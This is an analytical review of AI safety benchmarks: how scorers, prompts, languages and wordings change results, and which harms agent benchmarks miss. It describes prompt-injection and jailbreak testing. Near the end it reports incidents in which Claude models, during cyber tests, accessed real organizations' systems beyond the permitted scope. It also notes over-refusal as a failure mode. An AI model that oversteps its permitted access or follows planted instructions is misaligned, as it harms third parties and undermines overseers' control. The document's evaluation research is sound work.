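The number of dimensions in a table of scores depends partly on the scorer. Stewart and colleagues used the grades from HELM Safety's two judge models and did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applied the scorers from five harm benchmarks to 13 open-source models' responses to the prompts from all five, and found that the scorers introduced more variation than the prompts did.

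Some scores also depend on more than the language model. When *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* ran OR-Bench-Hard on Claude Opus 5, a separate safety classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. A factor based on such scores would partly reflect the filters that companies put around their models.

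TruthfulQA has a different weakness, noisy results on individual items. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models again, a typical model's result changed on 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. Much of this noise averages out over TruthfulQA's 817 items, but a model's result on any single item is hard to trust.

The strict cutoff for a pass on HarmBench could also affect the results, because a response that one judge marked down slightly fails just as detailed instructions for an attack do. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that a different cutoff might reveal distinctions that theirs hides.

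Finally, both analyses describe particular pools of models. The 81 models in the HarmBench audit are those that HELM happened to test, the newest from November 2025, and they cluster by developer. The factor analysis began with 192 models, 36 of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. It excluded 23 that had no results on at least one benchmark and another 35 because a scorer failed to grade at least one response. If scorers fail more often on strange or very harmful responses, the remaining 134 are not a random selection. The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal may be especially sensitive to the pool, since it reflects how developers have trained their models so far. It might barely appear in a pool of models like GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, which do well on both harmful and harmless prompts.

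## Can benchmarks be consistent inside and still disagree with one another?

Yes, and the clearest cases are benchmarks for AI agents, which act by calling tools such as email or a web browser. *Safety, or Just Capability?* ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 to test whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's.

- R-Judge gives a model 571 records of what an agent did, and the model labels each one safe or unsafe.
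- InjecAgent places planted instructions in the output of a tool, and a fixed rule checks whether the model follows them. The audit used 300 cases.
- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out 44 harmful tasks with several steps each. A judge model grades how much of each task the agent completed.
- AgentDojo also tests planted instructions, but the audit has results for only five models, which is too few to compare rankings.

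The researchers measured internal consistency by averaging split-half correlations over 50 random splits and applying the Spearman-Brown formula. The result was 0.99 for R-Judge, 0.98 for InjecAgent and 0.96 for AgentHarm. (R-Judge's score here is its specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless.)

The correlations between benchmarks are far lower. R-Judge correlates at 0.30 with InjecAgent and at 0.02 with AgentHarm, while InjecAgent and AgentHarm correlate at −0.33. The audit's median correlation across 18 models is 0.22, but that figure includes two capability tests, MMLU and GPQA. The median of the three safety pairs alone is 0.02.

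Too few prompts can't explain the disagreement. Correcting the −0.33 for attenuation gives −0.33 / √(0.98 × 0.96), or −0.34, which is hardly different. The scores of individual models show how far apart the rankings are (higher is safer):

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
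| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge, where it labels nearly every harmless record unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of ability, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Its InjecAgent score is also uncertain because the model gave a usable answer in only 116 of the 300 cases. The score would be 0.12 if every unusable answer counted as a successful attack and 0.74 if every one counted as safe.

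High internal consistency doesn't guarantee a sensible scoring rule. R-Judge's official score, F1, has a split-half consistency of 0.96, but a program that always answers "unsafe" scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. The program catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69.

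### What 18 models can show

Across the 18 models in the audit, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of only 0.02. Across the first seven, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that recognized harmless behavior were also readier to carry out harmful tasks. But a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model figure is also unstable, since leaving out a single developer's models can move it to anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39.

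The audit therefore has little power to detect moderate relationships. With 18 models, a correlation has to be about 0.62 before a study has an 80% chance of detecting it. Rough 95% intervals for the three pairs of benchmarks are:

| Pair | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.65 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 0.02 | −0.45 to 0.48 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | −0.33 | −0.68 to 0.15 |

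These intervals treat the models as independent, so the real ones are wider. The intervals for the first two pairs include moderate positive correlations, but none comes close to 0.89, the correlation between the refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The agent benchmarks are therefore unlikely to be interchangeable, though the sample is too small to show how they are related.

### Checks against other behavior

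A benchmark that disagrees with other benchmarks may measure something different or nothing useful. To distinguish these possibilities, *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared the scores with outside measures after adjusting for each model's results on MMLU and GPQA.

One outside measure was a jailbreak test, in which models received 50 forbidden requests in each of three published jailbreak templates. AgentHarm correlated with safety on this test at 0.72 across 19 models, compared with 0.21 for InjecAgent and −0.11 for R-Judge. The interval for AgentHarm is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled whole developers. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test also both rely on judge models from OpenAI, which could inflate the agreement. But when the researchers replaced AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini, the correlation was still 0.67.

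This is convergent evidence that AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests. It makes noise a poor explanation for AgentHarm's disagreement with the other two benchmarks. It doesn't show that AgentHarm measures agent safety in general, since the jailbreak test covers much the same behavior.

Another outside measure was success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a capability test for agents. The combined MMLU and GPQA score had a correlation of 0.60 with task success. The adjusted safety scores had correlations with task success between −0.23 and 0.19, none distinguishable from zero, but about 20 models are too few to rule out a sizeable link.

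### Newer models, similar disagreement

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 12 newer models in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They used AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules when pressured to meet a performance target.

Kendall's W measures agreement among rankings and is 1 when they are all identical. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), below the average of 0.25 for four random rankings. With m rankings, the average rank correlation between pairs is (mW − 1) / (m − 1), which is about −0.2 here.

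One of the four rankings, InjecAgent's, contains almost no information, though. Ten of the 12 models resisted every attack, and among the 11 models in the calculation, only Grok 4.20 failed any, with one failure in 50 cases. The benchmarks still disagree without InjecAgent. Published scores on the other three have pairwise rank correlations of about −0.3, 0.3 and −0.6. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 11 on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

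The conflict between InjecAgent and AgentDojo is harder to explain, because both are supposed to measure resistance to planted instructions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all 50 attacks in InjecAgent and none of the 250 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo result is real, arguing that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. They point out that four of AgentDojo's five workspaces, which simulate settings such as banking and travel, rank the models similarly (Kendall's τ between 0.76 and 0.92).

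Agreement across workspaces is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scoring fault could affect every workspace in the same way. If the two benchmarks' conflicting results are both genuine, resistance to planted instructions depends so heavily on the setup that neither score describes it in general.

### Benchmarks with the same label

The largest comparison so far, by Desai and colleagues, covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks because they were saturated and four because scores depended on models following an answer format. They then labeled each of the remaining 48 with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal, bias or privacy.

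The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. Many pairs of benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or "safety detection" (spotting unsafe text) had correlations near or below zero. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older, weaker models don't explain it.

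Except for summarization, two capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly as two with the same label. So a test of "knowledge" and a test of "reasoning" ranked models in much the same order, while two tests of "bias" might rank them differently.

Desai and colleagues also compared each pair of benchmarks item by item, predicting hidden responses both from one trait per model and from a separate trait for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail. Among pairs with the same label, separate traits improved AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal benchmark, the largest for any pairing of concepts.

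Some of the disagreement comes from the researchers' own labels. "Unsafe behavior", for instance, covers a test of knowledge useful for weapons, a test of whether a model echoes the user's opinions, and questions about advanced AI risks such as resisting shutdown, and there is no strong reason for these to correlate. The "bias" label has a different problem, because it includes the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ).

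As the earlier factor analyses would suggest, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference in absolute correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported BBQ as their only bias benchmark.

Gender-bias and racial-bias scores from the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than gender-bias scores from different benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. A developer who saw only the correlation within one benchmark might conclude that bias is a single, consistent trait.

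### Does a shared scoring format create agreement?

Desai and colleagues tested whether a benchmark's format, meaning how it collects and scores answers, affects which other benchmarks it resembles. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers checked against a fixed text, and free answers graded by a judge model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they grouped formats only by whether they used a judge model, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept disappeared.

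This is weaker evidence for an effect of judge models than it seems. Every benchmark in this test that uses a judge model is a refusal benchmark, so being graded by a judge is nearly the same as testing refusal. The concept labels also separate reasoning from comprehension, which the study had already found hard to distinguish. Format would therefore predict the correlations better than concept even if the judges graded perfectly, because it separates refusal benchmarks from capability benchmarks.

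Only SG-Bench's multiple-choice test separates the two explanations. It is labeled "refusal", but its rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice tests. Even here, picking the safer of two answers is a different task from declining a request.

These benchmarks also did not all share one judge. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and WildGuard each came with their own classifier. Four others used the same general-purpose judge, and replacing it with another barely changed the main results. But the researchers replaced it on all four at once, so they still shared a judge.

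A shared judge can create consistency that has nothing to do with safety. Suppose five benchmarks test five unrelated facets, and one judge grades them all. The judge tends to mark polite answers full of warnings as safe, whatever else they contain. Models differ in how often they write this way, and the resulting score bonus has half the variance of each facet. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, and the suite's alpha is 0.71. This passes the usual cutoff of 0.70, although the benchmarks correlate only because of style.

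The same bonus raises consistency within each benchmark because it affects every item. Writing more prompts would bring reliability close to 1, but the score's correlation with its facet would never exceed √(1 / 1.5), or about 0.82.

Real judges have such preferences. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%.

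### Swapping prompts and scorers

A better test of the scorer's effect is to change only the scorer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* did this with HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions, which all take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Each of 13 models answered every prompt once, and the scorers from all five benchmarks graded the same answers, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. A scorer here means the judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold, so the experiment can't show which of these matters most.

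The choice of scorer can greatly change a benchmark's scores. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer rated 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe on the same prompts.

Across the 13 models, changing the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 0.155 in the unsafe rate, compared with 0.099 for changing the prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. These figures also include overall differences in strictness, which don't affect rankings.

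Rankings changed mainly in the middle. Without the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which fails nearly everything, Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. But a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the prompts and scorer. The rankings would be most useful for models in the middle, where they are least stable, because a buyer would hardly need a benchmark to spot the models at the extremes.

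The experiment also compared categories of harm. The middle column below shows how well different benchmarks agreed about a category, and the last column shows how strongly that category correlated with the others in the same benchmark.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
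| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Models' fraud scores agreed well across benchmarks, but barely better than their scores on fraud and other harms agreed within one benchmark. A general willingness to comply with harmful requests would produce this pattern. The modified models probably strengthen it, since they comply with nearly everything.

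The benchmarks hardly agreed on privacy. A developer looking only at one benchmark would see privacy scores that fit well with the rest, at 0.69, and would have no reason to suspect that another benchmark ranks the models differently. Some of the disagreement came from prompts where the line between explaining and helping is unclear, such as those asking how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalized any substantial explanation, whereas others called an answer unsafe only if it included usable steps.

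### A coefficient that could be almost anything

Generalizability theory can express disagreement between benchmarks as a single number. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, common misconceptions, over-refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, one of which split a question into parts for several copies of the model to answer.

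For the five models with complete data, the generalizability coefficient of the average score was 0.25. If that estimate is right, another set of four benchmarks and four scaffolds of the same kinds would give averages that correlate with these at only about 0.25. The interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the total variance, the largest share of any source. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the estimated coefficient only to 0.51.

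The 95% interval for the estimate runs from 0 to 0.88, so the average score could be anything from useless for ranking models to quite dependable. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark alone raises the estimate to 0.58. Gringras accepts that the data are inconclusive and argues that such an uncertain composite shouldn't decide whether a company releases a model. That seems right, but the result isn't evidence that safety scores fail to generalize.

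In the study, removing the answer options from otherwise identical questions raised measured safety by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ and by 19.6 points on the sycophancy benchmark. This change also required a judge model to score the answers, instead of reading off the chosen letter, so the gap reflects the whole procedure and not only the models' behavior. Two evaluators could use the same questions, each get stable results, and still report quite different levels of safety.

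### What the disagreement means

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the benchmarks measure different facets of safety. Benchmarks tend to agree when they test nearly the same behavior, as with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, or AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. They tend to disagree when one tests how a model judges a record and another tests whether it refuses a task. The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found among eight benchmarks fit this explanation. If it is right, low correlations don't mean the benchmarks are flawed, but it is a mistake to average their scores.

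Three models resist every planted instruction on one benchmark and none on another, and benchmarks also give conflicting results on privacy. Differences in which facet each benchmark measures can't easily explain these conflicts. The benchmarks use the same name for the construct, so either the construct is too vague or at least one of the measures is poor, and a high split-half correlation can't show which.

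Small samples are a weaker explanation for the pattern as a whole. They make individual correlations unreliable, as the vanished trade-off showed, and they leave Gringras's coefficient compatible with almost any value. But across the same 53 models, the study by Desai and colleagues found weak agreement among safety benchmarks and strong agreement among capability benchmarks.

This is evidence against the claim that safety suites are uniformly redundant. The overlap is mostly between tests of plain refusal of harmful requests, and between categories of harm within a single benchmark. An evaluator who dropped AgentHarm because a suite already contained InjecAgent would lose much information about how the models differ.

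The lack of redundancy among the benchmarks doesn't make it safer to generalize from a consistent score. If the three agent benchmarks each measure a legitimate facet of agent safety, their correlations imply that AgentHarm's score correlates at only 0.40 with the average of all three, despite its internal consistency of 0.96. The average would have a reliability of about 0.98 across similar prompts, but its alpha would be about 0 if the three benchmarks were treated as items.

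## Which harms and settings do current suites leave out?

Correlations between benchmarks are informative only about facets that at least one benchmark tests. Suppose a suite tests refusal and bias, which correlate at 0.3 across models, but not privacy. Privacy could correlate with both at 0.8 or with both at −0.8, so the suite's average could correlate with privacy at 0.99 or −0.99. The suite's scores would be the same in either case, so no analysis of them could show which is true.

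A suite underrepresents a construct only relative to a written list of what the suite should contain. HELM Safety covers the six categories of risk that its developers chose. It looks much narrower against the ten categories that Li and colleagues drew up for AI agents, because it has no items on planted instructions, corrupted memory or harm from several agents working together.

### Three audits of content

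Three studies have audited large collections of safety benchmarks: *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), and the study by Li and colleagues that also compared agent benchmarks' rankings.

| Audit | Material | How they found it | How they coded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | 144 open text datasets, 2018 to 2024 | 44 from their own list, 51 from suggestions, 49 from references | Two authors reviewed each candidate |
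| Yu and colleagues | 210 AI safety benchmarks | Scoping review of the literature | One author coded each benchmark and another checked it |
| Li and colleagues | 40 benchmarks of agent behavior, 2023 to 2026 | Keyword searches, citations and conference proceedings | First author assigned risk categories, then three language models looked for errors |

None of these is a random sample, and the first two overlap (both include HarmBench, for example). The coding also involves judgment. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their counts as trends rather than precise measurements. In the agent audit, the language models suggested no change to 99.1% of the risk codes, but they had seen the first author's codes, so Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates reliability.

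Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 datasets were entirely in English. Researchers wrote about half of the datasets by hand, and very few contained natural conversations between people and chatbots. The growing interest in jailbreaks also left a gap, because jailbreak prompts represent a determined attacker rather than a vulnerable person who means no harm.

The number of datasets can also rise faster than their coverage. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. Developers also used few of the available datasets. Röttger and colleagues found results on just 14 open safety datasets across the release documents for 29 leading models in mid-2024. Sixteen releases reported some safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data, whose coverage outsiders cannot audit.

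Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk being tested and whether they understand it. They classed 170 as tests of known, understood risks, such as biased answers to template questions. Another 33 look for new forms of known risks, five cover problems that other fields have studied but safety testers rarely consider, and two look for behavior that nobody had predicted.

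Some of this imbalance is unavoidable. Researchers can write a fixed prompt and scoring rule only for a failure someone has already thought of, so testing for unforeseen behavior requires a search method. Other gaps are easier to fix. For example, 143 of the 210 benchmarks consist of exchanges with a single user message, and only 72 state which risks they leave out.

A list of topics also doesn't show how much each omission matters. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and few account for how often a type of request occurs. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (81%) and requests involving violence or extremism (85%). Yu and colleagues combined these rates with each topic's frequency in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Sexual content was involved in 5.9% of queries and violence or extremism in 0.8%,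 which implies failures in about 1.2% and 0.12% of queries. A suite without sexual content would therefore miss far more failures than one without violence or extremism, although failures on violence or extremism may do more harm.

### Agent benchmarks: many topics, similar settings

Li and colleagues counted how many of the 40 agent benchmarks are mainly about each risk. A benchmark can count towards more than one.

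| Risk | Benchmarks mainly about it |
|---|---|
| Harm from several agents interacting | 9 |
| Corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Planted instructions | 5 |
| Mistakes in using tools | 5 |
| Carrying out harmful requests | 4 |
| Breaking rules to reach a goal | 4 |
| Harm to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
| Inconsistent or unreliable behavior | 0 |

Seven benchmarks touch on the last category, but none focuses on it. This gap is a problem for anyone who relies on internal consistency, because the category includes whether an agent behaves the same way when only the phrasing of a task changes.

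Categories with many benchmarks can also have gaps. The memory benchmarks mostly test attacks that corrupt an agent's memory. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when its software summarizes a long session to save space. Li and colleagues say this loss has already led agents to take destructive actions against users' instructions. All nine benchmarks on interacting agents use sandboxes, which are isolated test environments with a limited set of tools. Across all 40 benchmarks, 34 use such sandboxes and only one lets agents act on live systems.

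Many benchmarks also leave out usefulness. Twenty-four of the 40 measure safety but not whether the agent completes legitimate work. An agent that refuses every task, or is too weak to finish any, could get a perfect score on many of them. Of the other 16, twelve report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them into a single score, and one tests over-refusal.

### What similar wording can show

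Sorting hundreds of thousands of prompts by hand is slow, so some researchers use software to sort them by wording. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) took prompts from five safety benchmarks and used a small language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then reduced each list to a point on a two-dimensional map and used an algorithm to group the points into clusters.

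They chose six clusters, although five scored better on one of their two criteria. GPT-4 then named the clusters from sample prompts, using the categories of one of the five benchmarks. The topics included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. The clusters were moderately separated, scoring 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among the benchmarks, GretelAI concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm.

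Such a map can help find near-copies and topics that one benchmark barely covers but others include. It cannot reveal a topic missing from all five. The names have a similar limit because they came from an existing set of categories. Prompt length may also have affected the map, since typical prompts had over 700 characters in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three.

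Distance on the map is also a poor guide to whether two prompts test the same behavior. "How can I kill a docker process?" resembles a request for help with a killing, but a safe model should answer the first and refuse the second. Requests about cybercrime and misinformation use different words, yet models that refuse one kind on HarmBench tend to refuse the other. The "orthogonality" in the title refers to the prompts' meanings. Bennion and colleagues did not test models' safety on these prompts, so the study provides no evidence that scores on the six topics are unrelated.

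### Changing the language

Even when a suite covers a topic, it may test it under only one set of conditions. In their MultiJail study, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much language matters, using the same 315 prompts in each language. They modelled the probability of a safe response as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

Here θ is the language model's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The discrimination, a, works as in other item response models.

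Testing only in English would make Grok look worse, and some GPT models look better, than testing in all ten languages. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 model configurations failed most in English, and 20 of those 22 were Grok or DeepSeek configurations. Averaged over 16 Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts explains little of this difference, since a check of Grok's responses found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2%.

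Translating prompts to add languages can introduce errors. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali as poor or unintelligible. One translation in the dataset changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car", so complying was harmless. Such errors matter for individual prompts, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

### Changing the wording or the task

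Small changes of wording can affect individual results without moving the average much. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in their standard form and in four rewordings with the same meaning. The average rate of unsafe responses stayed between 8% and 13% across all five forms. But depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in the standard form and an unsafe one in at least one rewording.

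Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, responded unsafely to 14.9% of the requests in their standard form and to 27.8% in at least one form. Trying more forms can only raise the second figure, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether chance alone could explain the increase. They sent each standard request to two of the models five times, and no response changed from safe to unsafe. Models also newly refused 6% to 18% of harmless prompts after rewording. The size of these effects may differ for newer models, and also for other rewordings, since three of the four used the same translation software.

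*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 31 models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 3.84% for plainly worded requests to about 55% when the same requests appeared in unfamiliar literary styles. Correlations could miss such a change completely. If every model's score fell by 50 points, the old and new scores would still correlate perfectly. In the factor analysis of eight safety benchmarks, the restyled prompts (AHB) loaded on the same factor as HarmBench. One of the two may therefore be partly redundant for ranking models, but neither is redundant for estimating how often a model fails.

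A low rate of unsafe help in chat is not enough to predict a low rate when the model acts as an agent. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave unsafe help on 5.4% of the standard chat requests in their study. Li and colleagues report that it completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, without any jailbreak. The requests were different, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of giving the model tools.

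Agents can also do harm when the user's request is harmless, for instance by deleting the wrong files. On OpenAgentSafety, which uses real software tools, ordinary requests led to unsafe actions in 50% to 86% of the tasks where such actions were possible. A refusal benchmark cannot cover this behavior because there is nothing to refuse. Li and colleagues argue that realistic environments reveal more unsafe behavior in general, and cite a failure rate of 23.9% on a benchmark with simulated tools. But the two benchmarks also use different tasks and models, so realism may not explain the gap.

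### Have the omissions mattered?

Two sets of incidents from 2026 involved behavior that chat benchmarks do not test. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models, as is standard in such tests.

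In the other case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations.

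Going by Li and colleagues' descriptions, none of the 40 agent benchmarks tests whether a model in a simulated exercise stops when it reaches real systems. The closest is probably ODCV-Bench, which tests whether models break rules under pressure. Of the 12 models that Li and colleagues compared on it, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate, at 12%. That result would have been a poor basis for trusting the model in a hacking exercise. The incident with its early version doesn't contradict the result, since 12% is not zero and the tasks were different.

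It is less clear that better public benchmarks would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic already knew of both problems, having described them in earlier system cards, the documents that accompany its models. Buyers, however, had no public benchmark for comparing these problems across companies in this setting.

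These incidents also can't show whether any benchmark is valid. A validation study would score many models, count each model's failures in comparable use, and check whether models with worse scores failed more often. Incidents come to light because something went wrong, and these involve only one developer's models with some safeguards switched off. The UK test provides a rate, 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent), but it covers only one model, so the rate can't be correlated with benchmark scores across models.

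Even counting incidents is difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. A second search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently. Its investigation may confirm or correct Anthropic's account, but it will not compare incidents with benchmark scores. Li and colleagues found no agent benchmark that researchers had validated against real incident data.

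### Narrow tests and narrow claims

Benchmark developers can fairly reply that the list of possible harms is endless, and that a suite that tried to include them all would test each one badly. A narrow benchmark is sound if its developers claim only that it measures what it tests. SimpleSafetyTests, for instance, is a reasonable check of whether a model declines blunt requests about severe harms.

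This is a good defense of individual benchmarks, but it requires them to state a narrow claim, and many do not. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 198 of the 210 benchmarks acknowledged some uncertainty, but only 72 named the risks they omit. A hospital in Kenya would not learn from a general warning about uncertain scores that every prompt was in English. The defense also doesn't excuse omissions that would be easy to fix. Tests of over-refusal already exist, so the impossibility of covering everything is no reason to leave usefulness out of 24 agent benchmarks.

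Results also tend to be applied beyond what the benchmark tested. Yu and colleagues built a deliberately narrow benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. By combining its failure rates with estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots and how often, they estimated that ChatGPT responds with inadequate empathy or understanding in about 100,000 conversations about self-injury a month. They rightly call such figures illustrative, because doubling the assumed number of conversations per teenager would double the total even if the chatbot's behavior stayed the same.

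## Can repetitive prompts be dropped without losing evidence?

A suite with missing facets can still contain thousands of prompts, and running them all may be expensive. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $10,000 to evaluate one language model on the original HELM suite through paid APIs. If many prompts repeat one another, evaluators could drop some and spend the savings on facets that the suite doesn't test. A small fraction of the prompts is often enough to rank models, but deciding whether one model is safe enough can require prompts that are useless for ranking.

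### Choosing prompts by information

A prompt's information is its discrimination squared times p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. If prompts are locally independent, the standard error of a model's estimated level is about 1 / √(total information). Twenty-five prompts with a discrimination of 2 give a standard error of 0.20 if the model's chance of passing each one is 0.5, but 1.0 if its chance is 0.99.

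To build a fixed short test, an evaluator fits the item response model to complete results from many language models, then keeps the prompts that provide the most information across those models. In adaptive testing, the evaluator chooses prompts separately for each new language model. The evaluator first assumes that the language model is average, sends the most informative prompt for that level, and updates its estimate of that level after every response.

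Suppose levels follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and prompts with a discrimination of 2 are available at every difficulty. The first prompt has a difficulty of 0. If the model passes, its estimated level rises to 0.52 and the standard error falls from 1 to 0.75. The next prompt therefore has a difficulty of 0.52. If the model fails it, the estimate drops to 0.17 and the standard error to 0.59. After ten prompts, the standard error is about 0.3.

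Researchers first applied these ideas to capability tests. Maia Polo and colleagues used 100 selected questions to estimate models' accuracy on all 14,000 questions in MMLU, with an average error of about two percentage points. *Metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed scores on six benchmarks with an average error of 1.24%. The researchers selected their questions from a pool of 28,632, using results from over 5,000 models.

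### Ten prompts or twenty-five

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests, one for each of the factors they had found in eight safety benchmarks. They chose the items using three quarters of their language models and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. For comparison, they drew random sets of items with the same number from each benchmark. The table shows how well each kind of test reproduced the full ranking of the held-out models.

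| Factor | Selected items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selecting items instead of sampling them at random helped a lot only for truthfulness. On refusal strictness, even 25 random items ranked the models nearly as well as the full benchmarks did, which is strong evidence that those benchmarks are redundant for ranking. But the selected items predicted the full refusal score with a typical error of 0.047, which is too large to reliably separate a model that fails 1% of prompts from one that fails 5%.

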